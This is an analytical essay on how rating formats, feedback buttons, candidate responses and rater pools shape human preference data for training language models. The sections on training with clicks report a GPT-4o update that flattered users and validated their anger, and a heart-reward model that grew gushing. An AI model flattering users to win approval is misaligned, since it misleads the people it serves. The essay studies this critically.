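A rating format can raise agreement by reducing error or by leaving raters less to disagree about. Suppose one rater scores two responses 5 and 4, and another scores them 2 and 1. Both prefer the first response, so they would agree perfectly if asked only to compare the two. The comparison leaves out how far apart their scores are. That difference is noise if the second rater is merely strict, but if the second rater thinks both responses are harmful, the comparison omits the most important part of the judgment, unless raters can also reject both.

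The painting study offers some evidence that comparisons reduced error. Experts had sorted paintings into high, medium and low quality through discussion. When the researchers drew one painting from each level, the rankings from comparisons put all three in the right order 92% of the time, against 86% for the rankings from scores. This tests accuracy as well as agreement, but only for fairly large differences in quality, and the comparison rankings were again based on far more data.

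Zhao and colleagues use comparisons to rank paintings, and scores from paintings on which experts closely agreed to place the ranking on an absolute scale. They do not recommend comparisons alone, because a ranking can't show whether the best painting is any good. A similar combination could help with AI responses, where Bradley–Terry rewards have no fixed zero. It is less suited to comparing groups with different values, because the fixed points come only from items on which people already agree.

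An overall comparison also combines several qualities into one judgment. In Ali and colleagues' data, people rated 20.8% of the emotionally aware responses as toxic. Two raters who choose differently between such responses may agree on how emotionally aware and how toxic each one is, but disagree about which quality matters more. Separate ratings of each quality would reveal this.

Repeating items could help separate the two explanations. Researchers would ask the same people to judge the same responses in both formats, in random order, and would repeat some items in each. They could then convert the scores into choices and estimate τ, the measure of lasting differences between raters, for each format. If comparisons only reduce random slips, raters should contradict themselves less often, and τ should stay the same or rise. If comparisons leave out something on which people consistently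 differ, τ should fall. Zhao and colleagues repeated items in both formats, so their data could support a first attempt, though only for paintings.

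## What forced choices and feedback buttons leave out

A rater who has to pick one of two responses can't report that both are fine or that both are useless. Some researchers have let people give those answers, and the results show how much a forced choice can hide. Chatbot companies collect another kind of judgment through feedback buttons under responses, but hardly anyone presses them.

### Accepting more than one answer

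The question of when Malaysia became independent, an example from Chua and colleagues' *Hidden Consensus*, has two reasonable answers. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, when Malaya united with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore. If most raters choose 1957, the majority-vote label is 1957 and doesn't show how many of those raters would also have accepted 1963.

In the study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local matters such as language, religion and privacy. Three AI models each wrote one response to every prompt. Three participants then marked each response as acceptable or not and wrote a brief reason. They could accept any number of the three responses. A forced choice would have produced a single winner in all 321 cases (one participant judging one prompt), but participants accepted more than one response in 225 cases and rejected all three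 in six.

On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each accepted by a majority of the three participants. Chua and colleagues see this as a sign that several legitimate perspectives on a question coexist in Malaysia, and that choosing one winner discards all but one.

The 79% is weak evidence for that. Participants accepted 625 of 963 responses, or 64.9%. Suppose every judgment were an independent draw with that probability, whoever the participant and whatever the response. The chance that a response gains majority support is then

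0.649³ + 3 × 0.649² × 0.351 = 0.717

and the chance that at least two of the three responses do so is

0.717³ + 3 × 0.717² × 0.283 = 0.805

The whole distribution is close to what these independent draws would produce:

| Responses with majority support | Prompts in the study | Prompts expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 |
| One | 21 | 18 |
| Two | 44 | 47 |
| Three | 41 | 39 |

The high acceptance rate is enough to explain the 79%, with or without shared local frames, but this doesn't mean that people answered at random.

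A second result has a similar problem, because it may depend largely on how ties were broken. Responses A, B and C had majority support on similar numbers of prompts (79, 80 and 73), but when the researchers kept only the most accepted response to each prompt, A won 57 prompts, B 36 and C 14. They conclude that picking a winner distorts which responses seem popular. However, the top responses tied on 44 prompts, and the paper allows any rule for breaking ties. If every tie went to the earlier letter, three equally popular responses would win about 56, 31 and 19 prompts, so alphabetical order could account for most of A's lead.

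The written reasons are better evidence. On a prompt about a kampung (village) proverb, all three participants accepted a response that gave practical cultural advice, and two also accepted one that explained the proverb as a gentle invitation, not a personal insult. That explanation depends on local knowledge. Other reasons are less local. On a prompt about Gaza and solidarity at work, participants accepted a second response because it balanced principle against career and offered realistic options, which people anywhere might appreciate. Chua and colleagues give four such examples and call them illustrative. Sorting the reasons for all 625 acceptances would show how often people who accepted the same response did so for the same reasons.

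How much the responses differed also matters. The researchers had instructed one model to agree with the user, one to disagree and one to stay balanced, but on sensitive prompts all three sometimes gave similar, hedged answers, so someone who accepted all of them may hold only one view.

Participants who accepted two responses may also have preferred one of them, but they did not rank them. A reward model trained on comparisons could still give a close runner-up a high score. The runner-up is more likely to disappear later, when optimisation magnifies the gap between the two. Chua and colleagues did not train a reward model, so their study can't show how much of this acceptance would survive training.

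### What happens to neutral answers

An urban-design project in Montreal did go on to train a model. For *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations and settled on six criteria for public spaces: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity. Eighteen people then compared pairs of AI-generated images of such spaces. For each pair, they saw three randomly chosen criteria and moved a slider between the two images for each criterion, with the midpoint meaning neutral.

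The researchers used these judgments to train the image generator Stable Diffusion XL with DPO, which needs a winner and a loser for every pair. They therefore left out the neutral answers and picked each winner by majority vote across the criteria. If a rater found the left image safer and more comfortable but the right one more inclusive, the left image won.

A single overall vote merges one person's judgments of different qualities, so it hides conflicts within a rater as well as between raters. It can also make raters appear to disagree when they don't. If one rater's label rests on safety, comfort and invitingness, and another's on accessibility, inclusivity and diversity, the two could agree on all six criteria and still produce opposite labels.

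After training, 25 residents compared images from the new model with images from the original. According to *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026), which continues the project, they preferred the new model in 700 comparisons and the original in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. The treatment of those 1,100 answers makes a large difference to a reward:

| Treatment of neutral answers | Share for the new model | Bradley–Terry reward gap |
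|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 70% | 0.85 |
| Count each as half a vote for either side | 60% | 0.39 |

Leaving out the undecided judgments more than doubles the gap. If undecided people had been forced to choose and had tossed a coin, the split would have been roughly 60/40, as in the second row. The share of undecided judgments, α, cannot be determined from forced choices. It was 52% here and may be quite different for chatbot responses, but this result shows that α can be large even among people who know the subject and care about it.

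A neutral answer can have several causes. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* reports more neutral answers when the images looked alike, the prompt was vague, or the criterion depended on something a picture can't show. Mushkani and colleagues also found more neutral answers for inclusivity and diversity than for the other criteria, and fewer for images made from human-written prompts than for images made from GPT-4o's prompts. Mushkani's doctoral thesis, *The urban right to AI* (2026), argues that cities should treat neutrality as a sign that a question needs deliberation and should not force it into optimisation. That is sensible when values conflict, but it won't help much when two images are nearly identical, and a slider with a single neutral point doesn't distinguish the two situations.

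A "neither" option would at least separate "both bad" from "both good". The Bradley–Terry model can't use that information, because both cases look like a tie. A developer could instead model acceptance of each response:

P(accepted) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r − t)))

Here r is the response's reward and t is the reward at which half of people would accept it. The Malaysian judgments are already in a suitable form for this. Some developers discard "neither" answers, as the makers of HelpSteer3, a public preference dataset, did.

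### The buttons in chatbots

Feedback buttons also collect opinions on one response at a time. Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *Constraining Participation*, studied the buttons in ChatGPT's early interface and surveyed 526 users in May 2023. When a user gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, a window opened with a comment field and checkboxes based on whether the response was helpful, honest and harmless. A user who asked for a new response could also rate it as better, worse or the same.

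| Form of feedback | Respondents who had given it |
|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 76% |
| Rating of a regenerated response | 63% |
| Written comment | 29% |

These figures are too high for users in general, because the researchers looked for people who had given feedback. They are more useful for comparing the three forms.

Cooper and Zafiroglu conclude that the design encourages quick ratings and comments about performance, and discourages discussion among users and feedback from groups. Users couldn't revise a rating after sending it, and people affected by the chatbot who didn't use it had no way to give feedback. The checkboxes made comments easier to sort, but they also showed users which qualities counted. People who had written comments were least likely to choose social or ethical concerns from the list as their main motive.

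Respondents might have written about performance whatever the form looked like, since most were young early adopters and 41% had already used AI or data-science tools in some depth. Only a comparison of different designs could show whether the form influenced what they wrote.

The basic controls have changed little since then. By May 2024 OpenAI had added a list of complaint categories after a thumbs-down and sometimes asked users to choose between two responses. In 2026, Google's *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* describes buttons for "Good response" and "Bad response", followed by an optional reason and comment. People with school accounts, and some with work accounts, can't add a comment. Google AI Studio, a developer tool, also collects votes between outputs, according to Google's *Feedback* policy.

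Clicking a feedback button can share much more than a rating. Under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs rating allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* says the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it. Google keeps reviewed feedback and the related conversations for up to three years. If a user has turned off activity saving, the feedback also includes their last 24 hours of chats, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*.

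These policies describe what the companies may do with feedback, but not how a thumbs-up or thumbs-down becomes a training label. Anthropic removes the link to the user's ID before using the feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed feedback from the user's account. This protects privacy, but unless some pseudonym remains, people training on the data can't tell whether two ratings came from the same person. They therefore can't separate lasting differences between users from one user's inconsistency.

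### Who presses them

Very few users click the feedback buttons. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns and 2% of conversations. In Cooper and Zafiroglu's survey, daily users were more likely than others to give a thumbs up or down, and people with experience of AI tools were more likely to write comments. Members of some organisations can't use the buttons at all, because Anthropic lets customers on its Team and Enterprise plans switch them off.

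The ratings are also a poor guide to how satisfied other users are. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that 76% of Claude's ratings in October 2024 and 73% in November were thumbs-up, and warns that people who rate are a self-selected group. A thumbs-up share of about 75% would be consistent with a true satisfaction rate of 90% if dissatisfied users were three times as likely to rate as satisfied ones, or with a true rate of 60% if satisfied users were twice as likely to rate.

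Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated this problem with a public dataset of responses scored by GPT-4. The raw share of positive ratings missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points when they gave it rough advance information about how often satisfied and dissatisfied users respond, but left it at 22 to 33 points without that information. They think any operator can get the necessary figures from its feedback channel, but the Claude example shows that counts of thumbs alone can't supply them. Their method estimates only average quality, so even a perfect correction would not show how opinions vary.

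### Training on clicks

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what happened when Meta turned heart reactions from its Meta AI chatbot into a reward. Users give hearts to about 0.1% of messages, mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, and often as a friendly way to end a chat. The researchers trained a reward model to predict whether a response would get a heart, labeling each response 1 if it did and 0 if it didn't.

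A user who disliked a gushing reply gets the same zero label as one who enjoyed it but never found the button, which required a long press on Meta AI. The reward model also sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, because users seldom send a heart when a chatbot refuses their request.

Han and colleagues combined this reward with separate ones for helpfulness and safety. In a live test, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28% more of them than the baseline, and its tone became noticeably more bubbly. If the baseline was near the usual 0.1%, about three more messages in every 10,000 received a heart. The test can't show whether the users who received the other messages welcomed the change. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and optimizing too hard for hearts produced closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

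In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. The update included an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI writes in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that user feedback "can sometimes favor more agreeable responses" and probably amplified the problem. The company had changed several things at once, so the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. But OpenAI had also relied partly on user ratings to judge a small trial before launch, and the results looked good even though some expert testers felt that something was off.

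### Written feedback

In a written comment, users can explain which part of a response was wrong or what they wanted instead, which they can't do with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Raters can also give reasons for their choices, as they do in the Community Alignment dataset. Users also give feedback within the conversation when they tell the chatbot what to fix.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested whether users' complaints and corrections are useful. They collected examples from real conversations and had two models revise the original responses, with and without the user's remark. An AI judge then checked whether each revision addressed the complaint.

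| Model revising the response | Without the remark | With the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model | 26% | 53% |

The remarks clearly helped, but an AI judge comparing the two revisions often missed the improvement. When only the revision made with the remark had solved the problem, the judge chose it 34% of the time for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. The exact figures are uncertain because the automatic check agreed poorly with a human one on real conversations (a kappa of 0.24). On errors the researchers had planted, where that kappa was 0.81, the judge still chose the corrected response only 55% of the time for Gemini, compared with 81% for Qwen. A developer who collects written feedback and then uses an AI judge to choose between responses could lose much of the feedback's benefit.

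This is evidence that written feedback helps models fix mistakes. It doesn't show that training on such feedback would preserve more variety, because the researchers compared revisions and did not train a model on the remarks. They had also removed much of the variety beforehand with an AI filter, which kept only the 47.9% of remarks it classified as applying to every future user with the same question. The filter was meant to exclude remarks like that of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later adds that it should be vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues note that such remarks could still be useful for personalisation, but a developer would have to know which user wants the vegan recipe.

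## How the responses on offer limit what raters can express

A rater who wants a vegan pasta recipe but has to compare four recipes with cheese can only pick the best of the four. The label records which recipe the rater picked, but not that the rater wanted a vegan one. A user who got a recipe with cheese could write back and ask for a vegan version.

If raters want something that none of the responses offer, their choices can't show it. The reward model can't recover that wish, because it learns only from differences between the chosen and rejected responses. If every recipe contains cheese, a vegan and a cheese lover may well choose the same one, and their labels will agree. Some apparent convergence may therefore come from the candidate responses and not from the raters. Near-identical candidates can also make raters appear to disagree, since those who see no difference may choose at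 random.

*What's In My Human Feedback?* describes a method for separating the preferences a dataset can measure from those its raters express. Across seven datasets, raters' preferences varied with the setting. Reddit users favoured informality and jokes, for example, while the raters in PRISM and in Anthropic's early dataset disliked them.

### What PRISM can and can't measure

The PRISM dataset, in which Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent scores, was meant to collect more varied judgments than earlier datasets. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) report in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* that 1,500 people born in 75 countries talked to 21 language models in late 2023. The researchers asked each person for six conversations: two about anything, two about something connected with their values, and two about something people in their community disagree on.

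Participants wrote their own opening message, and up to four models replied in about 50 words each. Participants then rated each reply from 1 to 100 on a slider that hid the number. The highest-rated model continued the conversation and gave two responses at every later turn.

PRISM is good at recording how strongly a person prefers one reply to another and linking those scores to their survey answers about themselves. It also shows that a model's popularity depends on who is asked and what they talk about. Even the most popular model among US participants would have won only 45% of the time against three randomly chosen rivals, compared with 25% by chance.

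The dataset from Kirk and colleagues can't show how often raters agree, because each conversation has only one rater. They partly worked around this by finding groups of people who had asked nearly the same question, such as seven religious and seven non-religious participants who asked whether God exists. Preferences still differed within these groups, but the system chose the models at random, so people were mostly judging different replies.

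The candidate responses also become less varied as a conversation goes on. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 27,172 turns, so about 70% of the turns come after the opening one. In these later turns, participants compared two responses from a single model that they already liked. Kirk and colleagues found that these responses were more alike than the opening ones and received closer scores.

### What people chose when the responses differed in values

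Even at the opening turn, some of the 21 models may offer the same point of view. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, tested this at Meta with a survey, training experiments and a new dataset.

For the survey, the polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or "What are some productivity hacks?", and picked one of four responses to each. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, wrote all the responses. One was its ordinary answer, which the researchers call the default. They picked the other three by hand from answers the model had written to reflect different values, choosing two that took opposite sides and one that was balanced.

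For 70% of the requests, the responses differed along one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel found in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational values (reason, individual autonomy, openness to social change). The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (personal freedom, tolerance, having a say in decisions).

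Zhang and colleagues scored each choice 1 if the response was secular-rational or self-expressive, 0.5 if balanced, and 0 if traditional or survival-oriented, then averaged each person's scores on each dimension. The averages clustered around "balanced", but a substantial number of people in every country clearly favored one side. The five countries looked much alike, so the differences on these everyday requests were within countries rather than between them.

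The researchers then had 21 models answer the same requests, and GPT-4o judged which way each answer leaned compared with the balanced response. In English, nearly every model leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Zhang and colleagues report that the English answers aligned with only 41% of human preferences.

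That figure is the share of people who scored at or above the lowest model score on each of the two dimensions. It does not measure how many people would choose a model's answer.

Participants chose the default response, a model's ordinary answer, 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with 25% if they had chosen at random. The main analysis leaves these choices out because the default usually leaned the same way as one of the other responses, so counting it would have tilted the scores. But the exclusion removes about half of all choices, and they are the ones most favourable to the models. In a second analysis that included them, the scores moved towards self-expression, though many people in every country remained on the survival side. Scores on the traditional dimension stayed balanced.

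Leaving out the default also means that each person's score depends on very few choices. Participants saw about 14 requests across the two dimensions, or seven on each if the split was even. An American who picked the default 61% of the time would have fewer than three choices left on each dimension. If everyone picked at random among the three remaining responses, three times per dimension, 37% of people would land on one side of balanced and 37% on the other on each dimension, even with no difference in their values. About 40% would score 0.5 or more on both dimensions, so random choices alone would produce a figure near 41% if the lowest-scoring models were close to 0.5.

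The spread of scores is therefore weak evidence that people hold firmly different values. Some surely do, and the survey data could help show how many. If people's choices on half of the requests predicted their choices on the other half, chance could not explain the differences between people.

The model scores show the direction of a model's lean more reliably than its size, because GPT-4o had to choose which of two answers leaned further and almost never had the option of a tie. An answer only slightly more secular than the balanced one received the full 1 point, the same as a strongly secular one. On the hand-labelled survey responses, GPT-4o's judgments were correct 80–84% of the time for traditional values and 88–91% for survival values.

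The researchers also designed the survey to bring out differences. They picked the two dimensions because these had divided people most in a pilot study, and they looked for clearly distinct responses to each request. So the results can't show how often values matter in ordinary chatbot conversations.

Participants preferred something other than the default between 39% and 65% of the time, but a normal set of candidates for collecting preference data would seldom have included a traditional or survival-oriented alternative. When the researchers drew four ordinary answers from one model, at least one was traditional in only 15% of cases, on average, and at least one was survival-oriented in 30%.

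Drawing more answers is an inefficient remedy. If each answer has the same chance p of being traditional, a set of n answers includes at least one with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the figure is 15% for four answers, p is about 4%. A developer would then need 23 answers per request to reach 60%, far too many for a rater to compare. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help either, because answers can differ in wording and still express the same values.

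### Asking for responses that differ

Zhang and colleagues instead ask the model to write all four responses at once and to make them "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely in that set. With this instruction, 60% of the sets included a traditional response and 53% a survival-oriented one, although it named neither.

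In one example, a user wrote "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", and four ordinary GPT-4o answers all began with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. Of the four answers written together, one offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and a third replied that life isn't all about productivity.

To test whether this matters for training, the researchers prepared three sets of candidate answers to the opening messages from PRISM, using 5,463 messages for training and 608 for testing. The first set had four ordinary answers per message from Llama-3.3-70B. The second had the original PRISM replies, which came from 21 models. The third had four answers per message that Llama wrote together so that they would differ in values.

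GPT-4o then acted as a rater who cares about a single value. For example, it always chose the most traditional candidate in one run and the most secular in another. The researchers used these choices to fine-tune two Llama models by three methods: imitation of the chosen responses, DPO and GRPO. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original model. A win rate of 50% means that training did not move the model towards the target value.

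| Target value | Ordinary answers from one model | PRISM replies from 21 models | Answers written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 49–53% | 50–53% | 55–70% |
| Traditional | 49–62% | 53–59% | 70–83% |
| Self-expression | 43–68% | 50–63% | 64–96% |
| Survival | 47–58% | 60–65% | 74–88% |

The ranges cover the three fine-tuning methods and both models. On average, the win rate was 56% with the PRISM replies and 75% with the answers written to differ. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a jump from close to chance to around 70–90%, which fits most of the table but overstates the result for secular-rational values. Llama's ordinary answers already lean secular-rational, which may have left less to learn, but they also lean towards self-expression, where the gains were much larger. Training on the PRISM replies had some effect for survival values, where every model won at least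 60% of the time.

If the candidate responses hardly differ in the values they express, GPT-4o rates them as tied, and the researchers then pick a winner arbitrarily. Most of those labels are random with respect to the target value, so no training method can learn the value from them.

The experiment tests whether a model can learn GPT-4o's idea of traditional values from its labels, so using GPT-4o as both rater and examiner is less of a problem than it might seem, even if that idea is slightly odd. With ordinary candidate responses, the model mostly couldn't learn it. The results are weaker evidence of how well the method would work with human raters, who also care about accuracy, length and tone, and who contradict themselves. A person with traditional values might still choose a secular answer because it is clearer, which would make their labels a weaker signal of those values than GPT-4o's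 consistent ones.

The GRPO results also need some caution. Models trained with GRPO on ordinary candidates tended to collapse into refusing requests, so the researchers usually gave them a stronger KL penalty, which also holds a model closer to its starting point. With DPO, the settings were nearly always the same for both sets of responses. Win rates were 52–63% with the PRISM replies and 64–96% with the varied answers, so the advantage of varied answers doesn't depend on the penalty.

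Zhang and colleagues consider the failure of ordinary sampling better established than the success of their alternative. They tested the alternative, an instruction to write answers with diverse values, only on the two value dimensions, where such an instruction should do well.

### The Community Alignment dataset

Meta then used this method of generating candidate responses to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons from 3,603 raters in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Llama-3.3-70B wrote every response. In the first turn, raters saw one default response and three written to differ; in later turns, all four were written to differ. Raters were told to rely on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want.

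Two features make the dataset especially useful for studying disagreement. Half of the raters completed at least 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM, so researchers can look for patterns in one person's choices. At least ten people also judged the same responses for each of 2,582 prompts. The earlier MultiPref dataset had only four raters per pair, which is too few to tell an even split from a modest majority.

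However, the prompts that raters share avoid many of the most divisive subjects. The researchers had Llama write these prompts and told it to leave out politics, human rights, hate speech, misinformation, and physical and mental health. Raters could bring up such subjects in their own prompts, but normally nobody else judged those. The overlapping labels can therefore show how people differ over travel plans, career advice or a chatbot's personality, but not over abortion or immigration.

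Community Alignment also records less about each set of responses than PRISM does. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026) notes that Community Alignment's raters marked only their favourite of four responses, so the order of the other three is unknown. Each choice therefore settles only three of the six possible pairs. PRISM's raters scored every response on a slider, which also gives a margin for every pair. Community Alignment's choices don't show whether a rater's second choice was close behind or unacceptable, although raters explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

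Agreement rates in this dataset will be hard to compare with those in others, because the same raters should disagree more often about responses written to express different values than about responses that differ mainly in quality. InstructGPT's raters, for example, agreed with each other 73% of the time, but they might have agreed less on a more varied set of responses.

An outside test of the dataset had mixed results. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, trained a small Llama model on Community Alignment's Indian labels and another on its Brazilian labels. An AI judge then scored the models' answers to 900 dilemmas against each country's profile in an international survey of managers. Training brought the Indian model moderately closer to its country's profile but did not help the Brazilian one. Models trained on data the researchers had generated from people's answers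 to values surveys came closer. Indian evaluators also judged the survey-based model's answers more typical of Indian values than the Community Alignment model's answers 62% of the time. In Brazil the figure was 52%, about chance.

This test compares national averages, but Meta's survey had found that people differ mostly within countries, so a dataset could represent individual raters very well and still contain little that distinguishes Brazil from India. The test still suggests that varied candidate responses alone are not enough to make a model reflect a particular population. Agarwal and colleagues also found that training itself removes variety. After DPO on their own data, the models for different countries kept only about 18% of the variation between the countries' real profiles, compared with 30% after training to imitate the preferred responses.

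### How alike different models' answers are

Many developers draw candidates from several models in the hope of getting a wider range. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, argue that this may not work, because different models give similar answers even to open questions. They collected real user requests with no single right answer and sampled 50 responses from each model to 100 of them. (They also gathered human ratings of some of the responses, which are a separate matter.)

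The similarity scores compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and random pairs of responses to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Responses from a single model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, the responses seemed to form two groups, one describing time as a river and the other as a weaver.

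Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues replied in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (September 2026) that these numbers lack a fair baseline. Any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic, a vocabulary and a format, so they will look far more alike than answers to unrelated requests. For a stricter baseline, Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs that answered the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70–0.72, and 20–32% of them passed 0.8. In the original study, about 61% of pairs passed 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to add variety. That is two to three times the rate of the stricter baseline, so some convergence remains, but it is much weaker than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* likewise describes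 that comparison as a reference for the scale, not a matched baseline.

Neither study has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a thousand human writers might do it as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but suspected that language models wrote most of the submissions.

The lack of a human baseline is a serious gap for anyone asking whether AI narrows human creativity, but it matters less for preference collection, where the question is whether a rater has a real choice. The reply's own data are quite discouraging on this point. The two groups of metaphors for time were really one dominant idea and many rare ones. Of the single-metaphor responses from 15 recent models, 85% used the river. If a developer drew four of these at random, all four would use the river 52% of the time, and a rater who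 preferred another metaphor would have no way to show it. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics tested, though, so this is close to a worst case.

Schaeffer and colleagues also tested whether rewording the request helps, for example by asking for an original metaphor that avoids clichés. All five rewordings made the embeddings more varied. Under the strongest ones, the most common idea's share of the classifiable responses fell from 48% to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas, weighted by how common each was, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The number of unclassifiable responses also doubled. Rewording the request therefore makes the most common idea less dominant, but it is less clear that it brings in new ideas.

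This is consistent with the Meta experiments. The researchers sent the model the reworded requests one at a time, so it could avoid the obvious metaphor and still settle on the same alternative each time. A model that writes four responses together has the earlier ones in its context as it writes the next. The Meta researchers also measured values directly, so their main result doesn't depend on what an embedding score of 0.8 means.

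### Choosing which differences to offer

When developers ask a model for varied responses, their instruction determines which disagreements the dataset can record. A request for "diverse values" produces whatever Llama associates with that phrase. If raters mainly disagree about length, directness or humour, developers might need a different instruction. The model may also fail to follow the instruction, as sometimes happened in the Malaysian study by Chua and colleagues.

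Moving too far from a model's ordinary answers may also cause problems, because Gölz and colleagues' worst case for RLHF arises from comparisons with responses that the starting model hardly ever writes. The Meta experiments did not test whether their response sets come close to this case. Community Alignment includes a default response only in the opening turn's set. Including one in every set would be an easy precaution and would also show how often raters prefer the ordinary answer.

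Raters can't express some preferences by choosing among finished responses. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) analyses what PRISM's 1,500 participants wrote when asked how an AI should behave. Participants often distinguished between what it should do by default and what it should do on request. For example, someone might want a chatbot to be formal unless the user asks for jokes. Given a formal reply and a joking reply to a message that doesn't ask for jokes, that person will choose the formal one and produce the same label as someone who never wants jokes.

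The most direct way to find missing responses is to let people write them. In the pilot for Meta's survey, about 200 people in each country judged sets of responses and could describe a better one if none fitted. They also wrote their own preferred responses to four other requests, which the researchers sorted by the values they expressed. Writing takes far longer than choosing, so a developer would struggle to collect hundreds of thousands of labels this way. But a few hundred written answers, collected before the candidate responses, would at least show which kinds of response a model has failed to offer.

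## Who the raters are and what data cleaning removes

Varied candidate responses are of little use if only a few people judge them, or if developers later discard conflicting judgments. The documentation of public datasets describes the raters and the cleaning. It can show that a cleaning step removes disagreement, but not whether that disagreement was worth keeping.

### From forty raters to thousands

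| Dataset | Raters | Raters per item |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | About 40 contractors, mostly in the United States or Southeast Asia | Usually 1 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data (2022) | Mostly US crowdworkers, about 20 of whom did most of the work | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 (2024) | Contractors from the data company Scale AI | 3–5 |
| HelpSteer3 (2025) | Over 6,400 people in about 75 countries | 3–5 |
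| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 1 |
| Community Alignment (2026) | 3,603 people in five countries | Usually 1, but at least 10 on 2,582 prompts |

OpenAI kept the group of InstructGPT raters small so that its researchers could stay in close contact with them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* acknowledges that the group did not represent the people who would use the models. Candidates flagged sensitive texts and ranked responses, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its researchers. People with a different sense of what is offensive were less likely to pass, so the screening removed some disagreement before data collection began.

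Anthropic judged its crowdworkers by their writing instead. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the company also tried an international pool but found considerably lower quality in informal spot checks. When it chose its regular workers, about 20 people had supplied 80% of the data. If that share held for all of the roughly 162,000 comparisons, those workers made about 6,500 each on average, and a reward model trained on this data mainly learned their preferences. Raters for Community Alignment made an average of 65 comparisons each.

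The chipmaker NVIDIA built the HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports raters from 77 countries or regions, but its list includes the United Kingdom and Greece twice under different codes, so the true number is at most 75. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada account for 85% of the raters for general requests and 86% of those for science and engineering. These two parts make up 58% of the dataset. Raters for code came mainly from the United States (25%), India (20%) and Egypt (15%). Only the multilingual part has no dominant country, with the largest group, from China, making up 13% of its raters.

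Even with a large pool of raters, disagreement can go unseen if only a few of them judge each comparison. Suppose 20% of people prefer the less popular of two responses. Three randomly chosen raters will include at least one person with that preference 49% of the time, five raters 67% and ten raters 89%. PRISM has only one rater per conversation, so it can't show disagreement over the same responses.

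Even these basic facts are missing for the leading laboratories' current models. Anthropic and Google confirm in the statements described earlier that they still use human preference data, but they don't give the number of raters, the raters' countries or the number of labels per item. How much disagreement the companies filter out is also unknown. Wang and colleagues write that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialist raters in 2025, citing a job board and two data vendors' websites.

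### How NVIDIA cleans its labels

HelpSteer3's cleaning starts with the prompts. Its guidelines required raters to flag and skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice, and anything unsafe. This is sensible for a company that plans to release the data, but it removes many of the questions on which people's values are most likely to differ.

For each remaining pair, three to five raters chose a number: −3, −2 or −1 if the first response was much better, better or slightly better, and 1, 2 or 3 for the second. There was no zero, though raters could say that neither response was valid. Wang and colleagues then processed the labels as follows:

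1. If any rater said that neither response was valid, they dropped the pair.
2. They kept the three labels closest to each other.
3. If those three labels were still more than two points apart, they dropped the pair.
4. They averaged the three labels and rounded the result to the nearest whole number.
5. If the result was 0, they released the pair as a tie but left it out of reward model training.

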